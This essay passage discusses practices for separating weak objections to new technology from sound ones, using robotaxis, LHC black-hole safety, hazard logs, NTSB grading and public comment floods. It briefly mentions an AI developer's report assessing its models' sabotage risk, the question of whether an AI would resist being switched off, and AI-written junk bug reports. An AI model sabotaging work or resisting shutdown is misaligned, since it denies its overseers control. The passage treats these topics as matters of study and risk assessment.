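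Finally, engineers could have tested all three objections before putting the cars on the road, using a dummy on a closed track, a borrowed fire engine, and a simulated blackout with hundreds of cars. Easily tested objections are valuable because people can quickly find out whether they are right, but being easy to test doesn't make them more likely to be right. "AI will stall" was also easy to test, since anyone could wait for the next models, and it was wrong.

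Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, especially when all of them involve the same technology. Common features are also easy to find after the cases have been chosen. Suppose someone checks ten unrelated features, each found in half of all objections. The chance that three successful objections all share a particular feature is one in eight, but the chance that they share at least one of the ten is 74%. The claim that AI would advance faster than experts said also proved right, even though it didn't name an everyday situation or come mainly from people who dealt with one.

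The case for preferring objections about situations that are certain to arise is stronger than these numbers alone make it, because it also follows from multiplying the probabilities. The European cases give some support to preferring objections from people with direct experience, but the agency chose those cases knowing how they had ended. A fair test would need a list of objections recorded before anyone knew the outcomes. Mazur's catalogue was partly such a list, but nobody seems to have made one for self-driving cars or AI.

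## Practices that separate weak objections from sound ones

A list of objections recorded before anyone knew the outcomes would also help people who have to answer those objections now. An engineer could look up who had raised a problem, what answer they got and whether anything had changed since. But people often write down a sillier objection than the one they heard, so the first step is to record each objection accurately.

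### Restating the objection

In 1960 Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who studied conflict, proposed that each side in a debate restate the other's position until the other side accepts the wording, and then say under what conditions that position is right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later turned this into a set of rules. The first, quoted in *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025), is to restate a view so well that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". Mark Zuckerberg broke this rule in 2016 when he answered his critics as though they thought false news was the only reason anyone had voted for Trump.

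You pass the economist Bryan Caplan's Ideological Turing Test if you can argue for a view you reject well enough that people who hold it take you for one of them. Brand and colleagues asked 600 people to give three reasons for their own side and three for the other side on veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent passed if people on the side it supported agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with their own side's reasons. About 54% passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a similar result for American party supporters.

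These figures make the writers look slightly better than they were, because Brand and colleagues first removed the insults. One participant had explained the case against vaccination by describing "one of those idiots who thinks they will become magnetic".

Arguing for the other side can also make people like their opponents more. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people defend either their own view or the opposite one. Writing for the opposite side warmed people's feelings towards opponents by 0.45 standard deviations, but the effect had disappeared a few weeks later. Debating for the opposite side warmed them by 0.37 standard deviations, and that effect lasted. However, the researchers ran the debates before the writing sessions, and only 52 people wrote, so the debaters and writers may have differed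 in other ways. Warmer feelings also don't show that anyone got better at telling a weak objection from a sound one.

Restating an opponent's argument can make people less open to it. In an experiment described in Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind*, people who came up with arguments for the other side moved 1.52 points towards it on a 100-point scale, while people who also had to imagine an opponent's perspective moved 0.39. Both shifts are tiny, but the researchers think the second was smaller because arguments in an opponent's voice fit less well with people's own values.

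*On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, says that people can pass an ordinary Ideological Turing Test by leaving out awkward facts. It proposes a stricter version in which experts question you at length and you may not use such tricks, and claims that nobody with a knockdown argument against a view could pass as its supporter. If so, the stricter test can't show whether someone understands a weak objection. A person could fully understand why Trudeau wrongly believed the jet had to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic and still fail, because they couldn't defend his belief once an expert had mentioned stopping on the way.

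A critic can also abuse the practice by rejecting every wording of the objection. After two attempts, it seems fair to record it in the critic's own words and move on.

### Answering once, in public

If an answer is public, anyone can send a link to people who repeat the objection. Skeptical Science, a website about climate change, answers each common claim on its own page. AISafety.info does this for questions about AI risk, including why people can't just switch a dangerous AI off.

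There is good evidence that replying to a weak argument is better than staying silent. In six experiments, 1,773 people read or heard a debate in which somebody argued against vaccination or against action on climate change. The speaker influenced the audience most when nobody answered. Giving the facts reduced that influence, and so did explaining the flaw in the argument's form, such as the demand that a vaccine be 100% safe. Doing both was no better than doing one. But these audiences got the reply immediately, and many people won't follow a link to one.

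A public answer can also go out of date. Waymo's answer about dark traffic lights worked when the company had few cars. An answer should therefore include a date and the conditions it depends on. A reader who replies "That isn't what I asked" should also be able to reach a person.

### Could the Large Hadron Collider make a dangerous black hole?

The question of whether the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world attracted plenty of ridicule. In 2008 the physicist Brian Cox used a four-letter insult for anyone who thought it would. CERN, which built the collider, also published a proper answer, which is worth following because it went beyond the first reply.

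An early reply to the worry about black holes was that any made by CERN's collider would be tiny and evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal critique, CERN's 2003 safety report relied on this prediction. But nobody had observed a black hole evaporating, so a critic could ask what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, answered that such collisions already happen in nature. Some cosmic rays, which are particles from space, hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. More than 3 × 10²² of these have struck since the planet formed. The collider was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over their lifetimes, or 2 × 10¹⁷ together. The Earth has therefore already survived the equivalent of more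 than 100,000 collider programmes (3 × 10²² divided by 2 × 10¹⁷ is 150,000). The Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has survived about a billion.

There is also a good objection to the cosmic-ray argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move very fast and might fly straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a black hole could come out slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Ellis and colleagues accepted this difference and dealt with the possibilities in turn.

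- If the black holes had an electric charge, ordinary matter would slow them down. Cosmic rays would have left billions of them inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect.
- If they had no charge, they might escape from the Earth but not from a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. Cosmic rays hit those stars as well. Black holes that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed them, yet astronomers can see very old ones.
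- If they grew more slowly than that, the Earth would last for billions of years anyway.

The report's summary said the black holes "present no conceivable danger", which was more confident than the argument justified. *The Black Hole Case* points out that the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, whose calculations the report used, had admitted they couldn't guarantee the Earth would trap such black holes in all scenarios. This is a fair criticism of the headline claim about the Earth's survival, but the body of the report does explain why the dense stars are needed. Four of the report's five authors also worked at CERN, so outsiders had reason to check it.

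### When the answer itself may be wrong

Three researchers at Oxford did examine how far anyone should trust a report like this. A calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the calculation is right, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

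Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument contains a serious mistake and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of disaster. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes Mangano as speaking of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the collider. Such a number is almost no guide to the real risk, because a mistake in the argument is far more likely.

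Mistakes of this kind happen. An analysis of an earlier collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, took about 30 steps to show that it wouldn't turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Even with a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The safety argument relied partly on the Earth having survived so far. This was another case of survivorship bias, because anyone able to make that argument must live on a planet that survived, even if most planets don't. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the bias and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

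Ord and colleagues praise the black-hole analysis for using several arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. This helps most when the arguments are independent. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. If the three instead share an assumption that has a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that all three fail is about one in a thousand.

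Ord and colleagues address the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also admit that their own paper might be mistaken, but even a 90% chance of that would leave the risk in the example at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate.

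"Probing the Improbable" concluded that CERN needed further analysis before switching on the Large Hadron Collider. That conclusion depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, which nobody knows how to estimate. Most bad arguments that the Earth will survive the next few days still have a true conclusion.

### Tracking objections until they are closed

Brookhaven's flaw came to light because two outsiders happened to look. Safety engineers try to rely less on luck by keeping a *hazard log*, a list of what could go wrong with a system, with a named person responsible for each entry. An entry stays open until that person shows that the danger is gone or small enough to accept. People writing a safety case can similarly record each reason for doubting their argument, with the reply beside it.

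A log doesn't help if nobody is concerned about its open entries. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance plane exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards in the plane's safety case open and more than 30% unclassified. He blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy had been similarly reassured by 24 shuttle flights.

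The NTSB, the American accident investigator, tracks objections to other people's systems. It can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publicly grades the replies. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists the grades, three of which are especially useful here.

| Grade | What happened |
|---|---|
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient solved the problem in a different way |
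| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient rejected the recommendation and persuaded the NTSB, for example by showing that it wouldn't work |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient disagreed, and the NTSB gave up trying to persuade it |

Someone other than the recipient of an objection judges the recipient's reply, and some recipients must respond. *Aviation Recommendations*, published by the US hazardous cargo regulator PHMSA, says the law requires the agency to do so. A reader can therefore tell an objection that failed from one that was ignored.

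The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page reports that the agency closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable in 2025. The high share of acceptable closures leaves out recommendations that are still open, and closure usually takes several years. PHMSA's list of open recommendations includes one on lithium batteries from January 2008. In its report on the 2009 commuter plane crash near Buffalo, which killed 50 people, the NTSB downgraded at least six earlier recommendations to "unacceptable". The agency had been tracking those recommendations, but the problems they addressed remained.

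When US agencies make rules, they generally have to publish a proposal and invite comments. Courts require them to answer the significant comments, roughly those that would be a reason to change the rule if they were true. This test is sensible because it doesn't depend on how a comment sounds or who sent it. But an agency may have made up its mind before it writes the answers, and a court will review them only if somebody sues.

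AI companies have started to publish something similar. In October 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and it published the report with reviews by an internal team and by METR, an outside research group. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. This is better than a report with no critic, but it is weaker than the NTSB's system because Anthropic chose whether to have a reviewer at all.

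### Experiments, forecasts and bets

Some objections stay open because the two sides expect different things to happen. If they can agree on a test, an adversarial collaboration can sometimes settle the question. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting different results on whether workers try harder for goals they have helped to set. With Edwin Locke as a neutral third party, they compared their methods and ran joint experiments. They found that Latham had been explaining the reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had simply announced hers. Neither had been careless, but they might not have noticed this difference without comparing methods.

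Joint research works best when the answer can be known soon, which may be one reason the forecasters who argued about AI risk hardly changed their minds.

A bet gives people a reason not to exaggerate, but what it shows about each side's beliefs depends on the odds. At the end of 2024 Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, bet Gary Marcus that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do at least eight of ten hard tasks, such as turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if he does. At those odds Brundage should bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%, and Marcus should accept if he thinks it is lower. Marcus could have accepted even if he thought AI had an 85% chance of succeeding, so the bet shows that Brundage was very confident but not that Marcus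 expected AI to fail.

Extinction is harder to bet on because nobody could collect if it happened. Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem in 2017 by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still around in 2030. Yudkowsky is in effect borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone paying a higher rate on a credit card might accept those terms without having any view on AI.

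### Protecting people who disagree

If everyone in a meeting agrees, a manager may appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as having someone who really disagrees.

*How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another member argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted identical arguments for both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts. The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their existing view, while the sincere dissenter led them to consider other possibilities.

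Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared the solutions people came up with when they heard a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The devil's advocate was known to agree with the position they argued, was known to disagree with it, or had a real view that nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because you can't really argue with somebody who is pretending. She also says a lone dissenter makes it easier for others to speak, even if the dissenter is wrong.

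Another experiment, with 201 employees and managers, had a similar result. Groups whose members really disagreed were less biased in the information they looked for, and disagreement helped more than a devil's advocate did. But these studies measured thoughts, solutions and searches in settings where no lives were at stake.

Devil's advocates may still be better than other artificial methods. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared them with a method in which groups debate two opposing plans. Of the 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate worked more slowly but based their plans on better assumptions. A company whose staff all seem to agree could reasonably use one, though it would do better to find an employee who has doubts and make it safe to express them.

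Protection for people who raise objections has to last after the meeting. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald after he told the Challenger commission about the argument over launching in the cold. The company relented and put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints after a congressman proposed barring it from NASA contracts, but few employees can count on that kind of help.

Since January 2026, a California law has protected some AI employees who report catastrophic risks. The largest developers must provide an anonymous channel for these reports and give whoever filed one monthly updates on what is being done. The law mainly covers staff whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents, so it would be less help to an engineer in another department who noticed something odd.

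### Two objections put to the test

The table applies these steps to two plain questions about robotaxis. The first turned out to be sound, but the second fails, at least for cars with laser and radar sensors.

| Step | Dark traffic lights | Dark streets |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic asks | What does the car do when the lights lose power? | How can it see anyone at night? |
| Wording the critic accepts | If signals fail across much of the city, will hundreds of cars keep moving? | Will the sensors miss a pedestrian until it is too late to stop? |
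| Answer | It treats each junction as a four-way stop, and sometimes asks staff to confirm | Lasers and radar don't need daylight |
| Test | Simulate a blackout with the whole fleet and the staff on duty | Put dummies on an unlit track |
| Evidence | Answers slowed and cars stood at junctions in December 2025 | Uber's radar detected Elaine Herzberg at night from 350 feet, and the car could have stopped in 135 |
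| Status | Open, and due for review whenever the fleet grows | Closed for these sensors, but open for cars that rely on cameras |

In the traffic-light case, restating the objection helps more than the other practices. "It treats them as a four-way stop" is a good reply to the critic's first question but doesn't address the second. The test has to include the whole fleet because the cars can block one another. A worried remote operator might also have predicted the queue if someone had asked.

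In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman says regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the phone network as well as the power, and then hiring more remote staff wouldn't help.

When a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg on a dark street, its sensors had detected her in time, but its software had failed to predict her path. The crash therefore supports the worry about jaywalkers and counts against the worry that these cars can't see at night. One detection isn't enough to settle the question of night vision, but Waymo's record adds evidence, because its cars carry passengers at night and its low rate of injury crashes includes those hours.

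### Floods, bad faith and the case for ridicule

These practices take time, and some people deliberately waste it. A speaker who makes a false claim every ten seconds, when each takes two minutes to refute, creates 12 minutes of work for every minute of talk. Others keep politely asking for evidence and ignore it when they get it. Without guessing at their motives, a respondent can send them the published answer, or ask which objection they think is strongest and answer only that one.

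Software can produce objections even faster. In 2017 the US communications regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million supporting repeal, and a college student had sent 7.7 million opposing it. An agency has to answer the arguments in comments, not count them as votes, so it can answer a million copies of one comment with one reply.

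Machine-written text defeats that defence if every comment makes a different, plausible argument. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, sent 1,001 computer-generated comments about a health programme in Idaho to a government website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who later tried to tell such comments from human ones did no better than by guessing. (Weiss told the agency, which removed them.)

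The maintainers of curl, a free program that moves data between computers and runs on billions of devices, paid rewards for reports of security flaws, and in 2025 they struggled to sort real reports from false ones. By July only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be real, and about a fifth appeared to be AI-written rubbish. In January 2026 the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the rewards. The project also warned people who sent "crap reports" that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public".

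Ending the payments seems the better of these two measures. It removed the reason to send junk, while anyone who found a real flaw could still report it. The threat of ridicule is likely to worry a nervous student with a genuine finding more than someone sending AI-written reports under a false name. curl also couldn't just ignore reports that came from AI. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find dozens of real faults in the program, and Stenberg thanked him.

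The case for ridicule is stronger when a prominent person keeps repeating a claim after seeing the answer. A joke is quick, people pass it on, and newcomers learn from it that the claim has a poor reputation. Despite his rules for respectful criticism, Dennett said that some people don't deserve such treatment and that it was a joy to "skewer and roast" them. In the Hungarian experiment, ridicule slightly weakened belief in a conspiracy theory.

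There is little sign that rudeness adds anything to a good answer. Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, ran four experiments with 3,226 Americans on arguments about vaccines and genetically modified food. Hostility made only a trivial to small difference to how persuasive either side was, which also suggests that one rude reply is unlikely to lose the audience. The harm falls more on people who are asking for the first time and can't be expected to know that the question is old. Anyone who still wants to make a joke should aim it at someone who has already seen the answer, and include a link to it.

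### When to drop an objection

An objection may be dropped unanswered if at least one of these is true.

1. It wouldn't change anyone's decision even if it were right.
2. It describes neither a harm that someone has seen nor a way that one could happen, and its author, when asked once, can't supply either.
3. A public answer already covers this version of it, someone independent has checked the answer, and nothing the answer depends on has changed.
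4. Ignoring it would cost less, on average, than taking a quick look.

If an objection has not been answered, someone should take responsibility for it and set a date for a reply. The reply can be a deferral, as long as it says what would end the delay, such as a fleet reaching 400 cars.

Applying the fourth condition takes some arithmetic. If *p* is the chance that the objection is sound, *d* the chance that a quick look would reveal this, and *m* the cost of missing it, the look is worth *p* × *d* × *m*. Suppose *p* is one in 10,000, *d* is a half and a look costs $100. If a miss would cost $1 million, the look is worth $50 and the company can skip it. If a miss would cost $1 billion, the look is worth $50,000. A second reading of the same letter is more useful if a different reviewer does it. The same reviewer will probably miss the same flaw again, so *d* is close to zero and the reading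 is worth almost nothing in either case.

Price calls the underlying principle "big bang, low bar": the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. He would also weigh the credibility of whoever raises the concern, to stop people from inventing huge harms to get attention. The second condition is a safer defence because it rules out the pencil example without requiring anyone to judge the critic.

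Under this rule, nobody may yet drop the warning that AI could cause human extinction. It would change decisions if it were right, its supporters describe how it could happen, leading experts disagree about the answers, and the possible harm is too large to meet the fourth condition. Nobody may yet drop "Why not just switch it off?" either, because it would also change decisions, its remedy is specific, and no answer to it works for every kind of AI. But people may drop the claim that *any* machine with a goal must resist its off switch if they link to *The Off-Switch Game*, which describes a machine that wouldn't.
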